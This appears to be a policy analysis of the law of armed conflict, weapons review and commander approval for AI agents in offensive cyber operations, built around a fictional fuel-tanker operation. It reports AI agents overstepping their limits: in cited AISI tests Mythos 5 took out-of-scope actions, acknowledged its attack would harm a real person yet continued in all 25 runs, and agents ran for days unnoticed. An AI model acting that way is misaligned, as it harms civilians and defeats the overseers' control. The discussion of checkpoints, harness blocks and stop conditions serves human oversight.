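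In the US, section 6.2 of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires a legal review of weapons. Section 16.6 covers cyber weapons but adds that not every cyber capability is a weapon. Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, infers in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (2025) that cyber capabilities that aren't weapons may escape this review. She cites an Army regulation that requires a review of any weapon the service intends to develop, so ECHOTRIBBLE should get one if the Army classes it as a weapon.

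That classification is hard to apply to an agent. An agent that has a command line and is tasked only with gaining access might copy files in one run and shut down a server in the next. A lawyer who classified the agent by its tasking might exempt it from review, so it is safer to classify it by the tools and limits in its harness.

The reviewer then has to decide what to review, because an agent's behaviour comes from the model, harness, tasking and network together, whereas a bomb's comes mostly from its design. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy ask in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) whether Article 36 reviews can deal with AI systems that adapt and may act differently after the review.

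A frozen model is easier to review, even if it acts differently from run to run, because the reviewer can examine the spread of outcomes over many runs and approve or reject the agent on that basis. That spread may shift if the provider changes the model. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured at one hosting company, such a change is more likely than not within six months.

An agent can also build tools that no reviewer has seen. Both Astra models built their own on AISI's Zero Energy range. If each new attack program counts as a new weapon, Article 36 would require a review in the middle of a run. A state could avoid this by reviewing the agent together with its limits, and approving it only for a named model version, a fixed harness and a specified kind of network. The approval would lapse if any of these changed.

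Reviewers also consider whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this rule to a weapon with a large random error in its 2007 judgment against Milan Martić. Croatian Serb forces had fired Orkan rockets carrying cluster munitions at Zagreb in 1995, and the tribunal found that the rockets could not hit specific targets from that range.

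The finding depended on the rocket and the distance from which it was fired, and the tribunal stressed that Zagreb was densely populated. The same rocket might have been lawful against troops in open country. Similarly, an agent that takes widely varying routes might be lawful on an isolated military network but indiscriminate on one that an army shares with hospitals. A weapons review can therefore set conditions for an agent's use, but a commander still has to check whether each operation meets them.

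### US rules on autonomous weapons

The best-known US rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) pointed out that the directive kept a similar exclusion from the 2012 version. Bobenrieth cites the directive as ensuring legal review of the AI systems that the United States acquires, but it can't ensure this for AI agents built for cyber operations.

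Some of the excluded requirements would suit agents. Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those of the weapon they approved. An autonomous weapon must also finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. An agent in an air-gapped network would have to stop, because it could not contact an operator.

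The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update within 90 days, or by about 3 September, followed by annual reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

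The memorandum covers all AI that US national security agencies adopt, including AI for cyber operations. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If contracts enforce this, a provider could no longer update a reviewed model unannounced. But the memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". An agent that always disables the tanker server, but occasionally does so through a civilian freight company, would meet that definition unless its requirements mentioned the freight company.

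A testing rule fills part of the gap. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which took effect on 15 July, covers code, including AI, that uses decision logic to cause an attack effect, and requires testing before operational use. Evaluators must document the conditions under which a tool would fail and keep evaluating it with data from real operations. The rule's roughly two dozen test considerations include reliability, misuse and collateral damage, but not predictability or consistency across repeated runs.

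A changed model would not automatically require a new test. Developers and testers have to report changes, including changes in the target environment, and recommend whether to retest. An official in each part of the department approves or rejects the recommendation. The instruction also excludes unmodified, publicly available software, so it would cover an operator's custom harness but might not cover an unmodified commercial coding agent that could do the same damage. In an emergency, a combatant commander can waive only some of the test considerations.

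### When is a cyber operation an attack?

The strictest rules on protecting civilians apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as violent acts against an opponent, including defensive ones. An influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, classifies a cyber operation as an attack if people can reasonably expect it to injure or kill someone, or to damage or destroy objects. The majority view in the manual is that stopping a computer from working counts as damage only if restoring it requires replacing physical parts.

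On that view, shutting down the tanker server for six hours and then restarting it would not be an attack. France took a broader position in 2019, under which disabling a system can be an attack even if the effect is temporary and reversible. Under the US manual, the question is whether the effects would count as a use of force if they were caused by physical means. The manual gives a brief, minor disruption of internet services as an example of an operation that is not an attack.

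Variability makes it harder to classify an operation as an attack or not, because the same tasking may cross the threshold in some runs but not in others. Suppose the agent corrupts a network device's firmware in 2% of runs, and technicians have to replace the device. The lawyer must decide whether damage that has a 2% chance of occurring is reasonably expected before knowing whether the rules on attacks apply. A cautious staff could avoid the problem by applying those rules to every operation in which an agent might cause damage.

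Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, deleting civilian records causes no "damage to civilian objects", so it adds nothing to the harm that a commander must weigh. The dispute came up again at a November 2025 workshop that Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, describes in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Some experts would protect only essential data, but participants objected that it is hard to tell when data stops being essential.

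This dispute becomes more pressing when an agent chooses which files to delete, because no lawyer will have looked at them beforehand. The Pentagon's new testing instruction avoids the legal question by including civilian data in its definition of collateral damage assessment. Staff who follow it will measure some harms that the law may not require them to count.

### Is a 1% chance of harm "expected"?

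The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Whether an attack breaks this rule depends on what the commander could expect beforehand rather than on the outcome.

Suppose the staff have rehearsed the tanker operation thousands of times and know that in 1% of runs the agent will disable a system that ambulance dispatchers also use. They estimate that ten patients would die if that happened, and judge that delaying the fuel deliveries would not justify those deaths. Whether the operation is legal then depends on how the commander should count a 1% chance of those deaths.

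The Tallinn experts disagreed about how to count uncertain harm. Most thought that an attacker either reasonably expects the harm or does not, and that expected harm counts in full. On that view, a commander whose operation has a 1% chance of killing ten people has to weigh either ten deaths or none. The answer is probably none, because in ordinary speech people don't expect something that has a 1% chance of happening. A minority would have let the probability of the harm affect the balance. A simple way to do this is to multiply the ten deaths by 1%, which gives an average of 0.1 deaths per operation.

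The majority's approach has a practical advantage because probabilities in cyber operations are often guesses. A commander who could multiply the harm by its probability might make a near-certain harm look small by guessing low. This argument is weaker when a team has measured how often the harm occurs over thousands of runs.

The all-or-nothing approach also gives strange results for rare disasters. If the 1% of runs disabled the controls of a dam and killed 5,000 people, the average would be 50 deaths per operation, but a commander who did not "expect" the disaster would count none of them. "May be expected" is arguably a lower bar than "will probably happen", so a reasonable lawyer could count the dam deaths even on the majority's approach. Neither the treaty nor the Tallinn Manual sets a percentage.

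Repeated use makes the problem worse. If each operation carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 200 operations is 87%. The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so a lawyer could correctly conclude every time that the harm was not expected, although the force should expect it over the 200 operations. Counting 0.1 expected deaths for each operation avoids this inconsistency, because the total is then 20 expected deaths.

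US practice for bombs partly supports ignoring small risks, because the first levels of analysis leave out civilians with less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The comparison is imperfect because a bomb's effects fade with distance, whereas an agent's rarest route may do the most harm.

### What a reasonable commander would know

International courts judge a commander's expectations against those of a reasonable person in the same position. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A US tribunal at Nuremberg had earlier applied a similar idea to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who destroyed homes and infrastructure in northern Norway because he believed Soviet troops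 were about to advance. He was mistaken, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because his judgement was reasonable given the facts as they appeared to him.

The standard prevents a commander from benefiting from too few rehearsals. A team that rehearses only ten times will probably never see a harmful route that occurs in 1% of runs. The harm could then surprise a commander who relied on those rehearsals, but a reasonably well-informed person would know that ten runs are too few to reliably reveal rare events, and would have arranged more if there was time.

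Klonowska reports that, on common interpretations, fewer precautions are feasible when an operation moves fast, so a commander may sometimes reasonably rely on an AI system's output without checking it. The workshop's participants also worried that people might get into the habit of not checking. The tanker operation is part of a planned offensive, so its staff would find it hard to say they had no time to check. A commander who had to stop an attack already under way could reasonably act on less evidence.

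Statistics from a cyber range may still mislead a careful commander. A reasonable commander would doubt any low rate measured only on a range with an easy way in if they knew how Mythos 5 behaved in AISI's simulations after its permitted routes failed.

### Precautions

Even if a lawyer concludes that harm with a 1% chance of occurring is not "expected", the commander may still have to take precautions against it. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. The duty to take precautions applies even when the likely harm is not excessive.

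In the tanker example, blocking the hosting platform that the civilian freight company shares would more than halve the chance of spill-over and lower the chance of success by at most three percentage points. A commander who knew this would find it hard to justify leaving the platform unblocked. The same reasoning favours a reviewed script that follows route A, if that route is still open. This duty therefore restricts a commander's use of agents more than proportionality does.

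Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Pouw and Pijpers point out that verification is already difficult in cyberspace, where a server has no clear visual link to its users and may serve both soldiers and civilians. They add that people usually take part in planning, but human oversight weakens once the AI system selects targets and acts. If the agent decides during the run which machine to disable, nobody in the command checks that machine beforehand. The duty still applies to the people who launched the agent, so they have to restrict it to machines they have verified or meet the duty another way.

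Verification becomes even harder if the agent disables several machines on the way. A lawyer might treat the whole operation as one attack on the tanker server, with the other machines as collateral damage. If disabling each machine instead counts as a separate attack, the commander has to verify that every one is a military target. This stricter view would probably rule out an agent that can disable machines it discovers itself.

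An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Bobenrieth's panel concluded that commanders must watch for signs of unintended behavior by an AI system and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful. They can do this with an agent that reports back, but not with one in an air-gapped network, where the agent may detect a problem that the commander cannot see.

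Artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them, but they land within minutes and cannot choose another target on the way. An agent may run for 15 hours or more, during which a hospital might move its records onto the network. The longer an agent works out of contact, the more checks on later changes its commander has to build into the harness, such as a time limit or a rule to stop if it encounters an unlisted machine.

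### Below the attack threshold and in peacetime

During an armed conflict, the treaty's duty of "constant care" to spare civilians applies to all military operations, but many of the detailed rules protecting civilians apply only to attacks. Pouw and Pijpers illustrate the gap with two allied states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy, disabling several military systems with severe consequences for civilians. State A regards the operation as an attack and applies the rules on verification and proportionality, while State B regards it as an ordinary military operation and does not consider itself bound by them.

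The two commanders would therefore need different evidence for the same agent. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this difference may encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold, to get the greatest possible impact from AI with little legal accountability. Variability makes that strategy risky, because a state cannot be sure an agent will stay below the threshold on every run.

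Pouw and Pijpers assume that most offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict. The law of armed conflict then does not apply, and a commander has to consider the ban on the use of force, the ban on coercive intervention in other states' affairs, human rights law and sovereignty. None of these gives a general formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

What officials foresaw also does less to protect a state in peacetime. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their instructions. Responsibility does not generally depend on what the officials expected, although particular rules may require intent. A state would therefore struggle to avoid responsibility for an AI agent's out-of-scope action by showing that the agent's instructions prohibited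 it.

The route can also determine whether an operation is unlawful. Suppose an agent stays on machines in the target country in most runs but passes through a server in France in some. France holds that another state's unauthorised entry into French systems may breach its sovereignty, so in its view the operation may breach international law only in the runs that use that server. The United Kingdom has argued that sovereignty does not create a separate rule against such intrusions.

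### Does AI change the law?

Bobenrieth's panel concluded that AI makes states' existing obligations more complex but may not change how the law applies. It reasoned that the definition of an attack depends on consequences, so it may not matter whether an AI system caused them. The workshop that Klonowska describes reached a similar conclusion, though not unanimously. Several participants argued that AI does not add to the possible effects of cyber operations and so changes them only in degree.

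This argument is convincing for the definitions but less so for proportionality and precautions, where commanders need forecasts as well as a list of possible consequences. Some workshop participants said that malware that rewrites its own code could make results harder to foresee. Participants also warned that a commander acting in good faith might not be able to get enough evidence, because the available tests often can't establish how reliable an AI system is.

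Both groups could agree that the existing rules apply and that commanders will struggle to follow them. Any disagreement would have to be about whether a commander may attack after taking every feasible step and still being unable to estimate the harm. On a lenient reading, the commander may go ahead, since the law requires only reasonable judgement on the information available. A stricter reading would forbid the attack, because nobody can judge whether an unknown harm is excessive.

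The stricter reading fits agents better. A commander cannot avoid most of the uncertainty of war, but chooses to accept the uncertainty that comes from a free-roaming agent, which a tighter harness or a fixed script would reduce. The lenient reading is more persuasive when the alternatives are worse, for example if the only other way to stop the tankers is to bomb a depot next to houses.

Test evidence is also less scarce than when the two groups met in late 2025. AISI has since counted out-of-scope actions in 122 runs, and its replays show which conditions make them more common. With enough repetitions, teams can measure an agent's behaviour on a range, but they still can't test the agent on the opponent's network. The participants' doubts about foreseeing results therefore apply mainly to the move from the range to the target.

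Pouw and Pijpers trace many of the supposed problems of AI in cyber operations to vague legal terms, the nature of cyberspace or AI in general. For example, lawyers argued about "excessive" harm long before computers, conventional malware already raised the dispute over when an operation counts as an attack, and adaptive drones pose the same problem for weapons reviews as cyber agents do. Knowing the source of a problem helps in deciding what to fix, because a new treaty on cyber agents would not settle the meaning of "excessive". But a commander still has to deal with the problem.

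They suspect that something unique remains once those three sources are set aside, because AI-enabled cyber operations combine all three, but they expect its exact form to depend on how a force uses the AI. Language-model agents may be one example, since neither conventional malware nor a drone could have improvised the campaign against a software maintainer in AISI's July tests. Reviewers who listed possible harms from experience with malware or drones would probably not have included such a campaign.

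### Proposals to ban unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in 2021, recommending that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and limiting what the rest could target and where and for how long forces could use them.

The recommendation does not clearly cover cyber agents. The Red Cross describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention, after its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. This fits a missile that homes in on radar signals better than an agent that reads text from a network. An agent that wrecks industrial machinery might count as applying force, but one that stops a scheduling server for six hours probably would not. The reason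 for the recommended ban applies to both agents, since a commander who cannot predict an agent's effects cannot limit them.

If the ban did cover agents, its effect would depend on the meaning of "sufficiently". The ban would rule out almost any use of language models if it excluded every nondeterministic system. If it excluded only systems whose civilian harm nobody can estimate, it would permit an agent with a restrictive harness and thousands of rehearsals, but not one that moves without restriction through an unmapped network.

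Governments have discussed similar wording in a UN expert group in Geneva that has been drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier draft called on states to ensure that the effects of such weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft of 18 December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had dropped this wording, and asked for its return. The December draft bars states from acquiring such weapons if they cannot be used in line with the law of armed conflict, except for training and developing countermeasures.

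*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that others at a January consultation also missed the old wording, and that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems altogether. At the expert group's September session, Australia said a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful, according to a United Nations transcript. It supported adding a qualifier such as "adequately" because such terms also have separate technical meanings. Australia's test would suit agents because it concerns what a commander needs to know about the effects and does not require identical runs.

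The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a later United Nations meeting. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey had said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to human control and judgement set no new legal standards. The report therefore gives a commander no binding test of predictability.

The November talks did not produce one either. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press account, reported that the talks ended with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, and that efforts to establish rules had "run aground". Because the talks concern lethal weapons, an agent that only disables servers may fall outside any eventual rules, even if the drafters restore the wording on predictability.

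## How much evidence should a commander want before approving?

The amount of evidence a commander needs before approving the use of an agent depends on how much the agent is left to decide, how often the force will use it, and how bad its worst action could be. A lawyer can advise whether an operation would be lawful if the staff's forecast is right, but the commander has to decide whether the forecast is good enough to act on, and bears responsibility if it is wrong.

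### What a commander accepts

US Army commanders are responsible for more than what they order or foresee. Army Regulation 600-20, which Bobenrieth quotes in her article for the Lieber Institute, makes them "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". That includes the actions of an agent the command launches. If the agent shut down a hospital's records, the Army could reprimand or remove the commander even if nobody had broken the law.

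Criminal liability is narrower. The best-known American case was against Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. A US military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops, who killed many thousands of civilians. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946, but it remains controversial, partly because the American advance had cut Yamashita's communications with many of his troops. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I later set a more careful test. Superiors are liable if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not do everything feasible to prevent it.

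An agent is not a person and cannot commit a war crime, so these rules on subordinates don't fit it well. A court would probably look at the commander's own decision to launch. Yamashita's defence that he had lost contact would be weaker in that case, because a commander who sends an agent into an air-gapped network gives up contact deliberately. Rehearsal logs would also count as information. If an agent went out of scope in 3 of 200 rehearsals, its commander could hardly claim to be surprised if it did so in an operation.

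The panel Bobenrieth describes concluded that commanders must weigh the risks of both using and not using an autonomous system. Happe and colleagues reach a similar view by analogy with agency law, under which whoever delegates a task stays responsible for its foreseeable results. They make an exception where the model or tool contains hidden malicious features.

### Who approves US operations

Public documents show who has authority to approve offensive cyber operations, but not who approves a particular one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2012 affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct offensive cyber operations when the president directs it to. A classified 2012 directive under President Obama required other agencies to approve significant operations. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13),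 also classified, which reportedly gives more authority to the head of Cyber Command. According to a separate Congressional Research Service paper, Trump also delegated extra authority over certain operations to the secretary of defense.

In 2018 Congress also classified secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", so they do not need the written presidential finding that the law requires for covert action. The head of Cyber Command directs and coordinates the operations, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. In April 2025 Cyber Command's acting head told senators that NSPM-13 had increased the command's ability to carry out operations tenfold (DefenseScoop, 2025).

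Little in this arrangement has visibly changed since, though a classified change could have escaped notice. In May 2025 Katie Sutton, then the nominee to run Pentagon cyber policy, promised to reassess NSPM-13, according to The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reported that by September 2026 she was in the job and still traced the military's authority to 2018. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that the national cyber strategy of March 2026 "affords additional operational latitude", but he did not explain what that latitude was. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* found it unclear whether the administration would ask for new authority.

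The visible change is a separate channel for private companies, which the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* created in August 2026. Vetted US companies attack foreign criminal groups under government control, and one official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security approve the operations. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, compares this approval process to NSPM-13's.

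Sutton also said in September that commanders' demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". Agents could help fill that gap, so commanders may come under pressure to approve them. But a shortage of human operators has no bearing on whether an agent is ready.

### Oversight at Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command, which wants to buy ECHOTRIBBLE, says it is cautious with the agents it already runs. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported in August 2026 that a small task force, set up in April, was building agents for jobs such as data engineer and host analyst. Seventeen teams of agents were searching the Pentagon's own network every day. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," said Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head.

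After staff watch an agent do a routine task, a governance board at US Army Cyber Command decides whether the agent still needs a human in the loop for that task, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). In October, Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop. New agents practise in an isolated environment before they enter the Army's part of the network, and the command loosens their limits as they learn. Eubank said none of them "have strayed to this point", according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026).

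Eubank did not say how many runs the agents had made or what counted as straying. If each of the 17 teams had made one independent run a day in the 54 days between his August and October remarks, the clean record would cover 918 runs and put the rate of straying below about 0.3%. But whenever the command loosens the limits, it changes the harness, so a record built under tight limits is weak evidence of how agents will behave under looser ones. AISI's rates for Mythos 5 may not apply to the command's agents either, because the command deliberately avoids the leading commercial models.

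These statements mostly concern agents on the Army's own networks, although Eubank has said that the command also uses AI to attack. The Army has a map of its own networks, and it can switch off a machine that an agent has disrupted and restore it from a backup. It cannot count on any of this on an opponent's network.

Humans would also have to check on agents more often. Ceder reports that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, so an agent could finish an attack between two daily check-ins. Staff who watch continuously could still intervene, but only if the agent can report back.

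Eubank's staff are also working out when to accept more risk. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reported that he asked them for a "risk acceptance continuum" after a July exercise that simulated a cyber war in the Pacific. Under such a policy, agents might have more freedom in war than in peace. The exercise dealt with defence, where a slow response lets the attacker in. That reason for accepting more risk seldom applies to a planned attack, because the attacker usually picks the time.

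### People vary too

It may seem unfair to demand hundreds of rehearsals from an agent when commanders approve human teams without knowing every step they will take. Another team would do the job differently, and so might the same team on another day. The commander knows the team's target, limits and training, and relies on its record and its understanding of the purpose. An agent can also build up a record and receive a statement of purpose, so by this argument a commander who accepts variation in people should accept it in agents on the same evidence.

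*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) defends the later steps. Nichols, who learned command in the US military and runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, proposes that the Pentagon treat agents as subordinates, certify them on particular tasks, and observe how they perform when cut off from their commanders.

Good evidence shows that people vary. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each made between 3 and 13 valid findings, for a total of 69 covering 49 different weaknesses. Most participants found the same two weaknesses, but usually only one or two people found each of the others. The researchers also tested two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent system they built, with different models. One version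 outscored nine of the ten people.

This shows how much people differ from one another, but not how much one person varies from day to day, because each person worked only once. The size of the network also added to the variety. Ten professionals sent to disable one named server would probably have acted more alike.

No person or agent went out of scope, but both samples are small. Ten human attempts with no violations are compatible with a true rate of going out of scope of up to 26%, and the five agent set-ups that submitted any findings are compatible with a rate of up to 45%. A researcher also watched the agents throughout and could stop them. The study therefore can't show whether agents are as trustworthy as people, and a commander would need other reasons to trust either.

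A commander can question human operators, and although people misjudge what they will do and invent reasons afterwards, a trained operator's answer is usually some guide to how that operator will act. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, but it continued in all 25 runs. A commander should therefore give an agent's assurances very little weight.

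A better reply appeals to responsibility, though it does not show that nobody would be responsible for an agent. Nichols accepts that an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions and concludes that commanders must take responsibility for every risk, which Army regulations require anyway. The commander does lose deterrence, because a human operator who might go to prison has a personal reason to stop and ask. Developers can retrain or withdraw an agent, but there is little evidence that the prospect of this makes the agent more careful.

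Copies of one model may also share a fault. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a machine with a graphical web page, but neither version of ARTEMIS found it without hints, because both handled graphical pages poorly. The two versions used different models, so the shared weakness probably came from the harness.

A fault shared by every copy of an agent changes how harm is distributed over many operations. Suppose a force runs 20 operations, each with a 5% chance of a serious mistake, so it should expect one mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 400. If every mistake comes from a single fault in all the copies, there is a 5% chance that all 20 operations go wrong.

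But people share faults too. All ten professionals missed a flaw in an old server because their browsers refused to open its page, while both versions of ARTEMIS found it. Identical copies of an agent share more faults than people do, but their uniformity also has an advantage. A thousand rehearsals by one copy are evidence about every identical copy. No human team could rehearse that many times, and its results would reveal little about the next team.

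A stronger reply is that an agent's record on one task is weaker evidence of how it will do on another than a person's record would be. Nichols cites METR's tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A person who could do the first would almost certainly manage the second. Commanders rely on this when they assume that an operator trained on one network will show ordinary sense on another. Nichols sensibly proposes certifying agents by task, but that supports approval only for tasks close to the ones tested.

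Speed also matters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took 17,600 actions in four days, and a supervisor has far less time to notice a mistake at that pace than when a person is typing.

Human operators also vary, so a commander need not know every step an agent will take in advance. But the commander is justified in asking for more evidence about an agent than about a human operator, because the two differ in transfer, shared faults and speed. This is particularly true when the operation depends on the agent's judgement in situations nobody rehearsed. A commander can reduce that dependence by approving a narrower operation.

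### What exactly is the commander approving?

In a fictional operation to disable the server that schedules an opponent's fuel tankers, a commander could approve a fixed plan, a set of permitted actions and targets, or an outcome that the agent may reach by any method.

A fixed plan is a reviewed script that runs without the model, so the commander mainly needs evidence that the team's copy of the network is accurate and still current. A human checkpoint just before the script takes down the server lets someone confirm that it is still the right machine. Review takes time before launch. The script itself then runs at machine speed, but the force loses the ability to adapt.

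With a bounded set, the commander approves a list of what the agent may do. The agent might be allowed to move among 20 named machines and read files there, but to stop only the scheduling service. The commander then needs test results showing that the harness enforces the list, and enough rehearsals to estimate the harm the agent can do within it. Those rehearsals must include ranges where the agent has no permitted way to succeed.

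Human checkpoints help most here, if the staff use them sparingly. At the pace of the Hugging Face agents, a person would have to approve an action about every 20 seconds if every action needed approval. If only 1% did, a reviewer would get 44 requests a day, enough to fill a working day at ten minutes each. Checkpoints also slow the agent down. Ten half-hour waits would add five hours to a 15.4-hour run, and defenders could notice the agent while it waits.

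People may also approve whatever the agent proposes. Happe and colleagues warn that operators who rely too much on a model can approve destructive operations even at a checkpoint meant to prevent them. A team can measure this by planting harmful requests in rehearsals. If reviewers reject 27 of 30, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 74% to 97%. If 5% of runs include a harmful request, a reviewer who catches 90% of them would approve one in 0.5% of runs, and an inattentive reviewer who catches half would approve one in 2.5%.

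If the commander approves only an outcome, such as "stop the tankers' schedules by 02:00", the agent chooses the route, the tools and the machines it disrupts. This kind of approval is attractive because the force gives up no speed, and ECHOTRIBBLE's requirement for "minimal human oversight" points towards it. The evidence would have to cover every kind of network the agent might meet, including ones where no acceptable route exists, and nobody has published anything close to that. An agent out of contact would have no human checkpoints after launch, and adding them would turn the approval back into one for a bounded set.

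Approving an outcome is easier to defend when the network limits the harm. If intelligence confirms that an isolated military network has no civilian links, the agent can do less damage there whatever route it takes, and the commander is relying on the intelligence rather than on the agent.

When an opponent's network also serves civilians, approving a bounded set of actions is usually the best choice. A fixed plan is safer as long as its route stays open. If commanders approve only an outcome, they accept responsibility for choices by the agent that no available evidence can predict.

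### How many runs are enough?

No published US rule sets the number of rehearsals an agent needs, but a commander can work one out from the risk the force will tolerate. Suppose the force plans N operations and accepts a total chance R of at least one serious harm. When R is small, each operation can carry a risk of about R/N. Since n clean runs show that a rate is below about 3/n, the team needs roughly

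n = 3N / R

clean rehearsals. For a single operation with a tolerance of 1%, that is 300. For 200 operations with a total tolerance of 10%, each operation can carry a risk of 0.05%, and the team needs 6,000.

A well-tested block in the harness reduces this number. If testers fail to get past it in 3,000 attempts, an agent that tried to get out in half of its operations would probably succeed in at most about 0.05% of all operations, which meets the same tolerance. Some full rehearsals are still necessary in case the agent finds a method the testers did not try.

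How much risk to tolerate is a judgement that can't be derived from statistics. The tolerance should be lower when the worst plausible harm is greater, and it also depends on the alternatives. A commander who could wait a week should tolerate less risk than one whose only other option is an air strike.

### An approval file

The White House's August memorandum offers a public model for the paperwork, although it was written for contractors and does not mention AI agents. The two officials must review every operation and approve it in writing, using standard templates, before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force. A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, reduce the harm and report at once. The government reassesses each company at least once a year and can require it to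 post a bond of at least $1 million.

The proposed file below adapts those requirements to agents and adds the statistics needed for the test evidence. Its entries are fictional and describe the tanker operation with a bounded set of actions.

| Entry | Tanker operation |
|---|---|
| Scope of approval | Move among 20 named machines, read files there, run one reviewed script that stops the scheduling service |
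| Version | Exact model weights, harness, tasking and temperature, each with a digital fingerprint |
| Runs | 600 on five different ranges, including 100 with every permitted route closed |
| Success | 435 of the 500 runs with an open route (87%, interval 84–90%) |
| Spill-over | 12 of 600 runs (2%, interval 1.1–3.5%) |
| Actions outside the 20 machines | None in 600 runs (rate below 0.5%) |
| Worst observed action | Locked every administrator account on a shared file server, in one run with all routes closed |
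| Differences between range and target | No live defenders on the range; software confirmed on only 14 of the 20 machines |
| Stop conditions | An unlisted machine answers, 10 hours pass, contact fails for 30 minutes, or the target fails an identity check |
| Expiry | 21 days, or any change to the version or to the target's known software |

The intervals assume that the runs are independent, so the file has to include the number of ranges. With 120 runs on each range, a correlation of only 0.01 between runs on the same range would make the 600 runs equivalent to about 274 independent runs. The upper limit for actions outside the 20 machines would then be 1.1% instead of 0.5%.

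The worst observed action needs its own entry because a 2% rate of harm does not show how bad the harm was. The commander, or an officer who did not build the agent, should read the log of that run. If it shows that only a practical obstacle prevented something worse, the team should be suspicious of the clean record on outside actions.

The harness has to enforce the stop conditions. The memorandum tells a company to stop when it discovers it has exceeded its limits, but this works only if someone is monitoring the operation. In July, AISI's agents ran for up to three days before its staff noticed the traffic. An agent that loses contact should stop by itself, in a way the team has rehearsed, because stopping halfway can also leave a system damaged.

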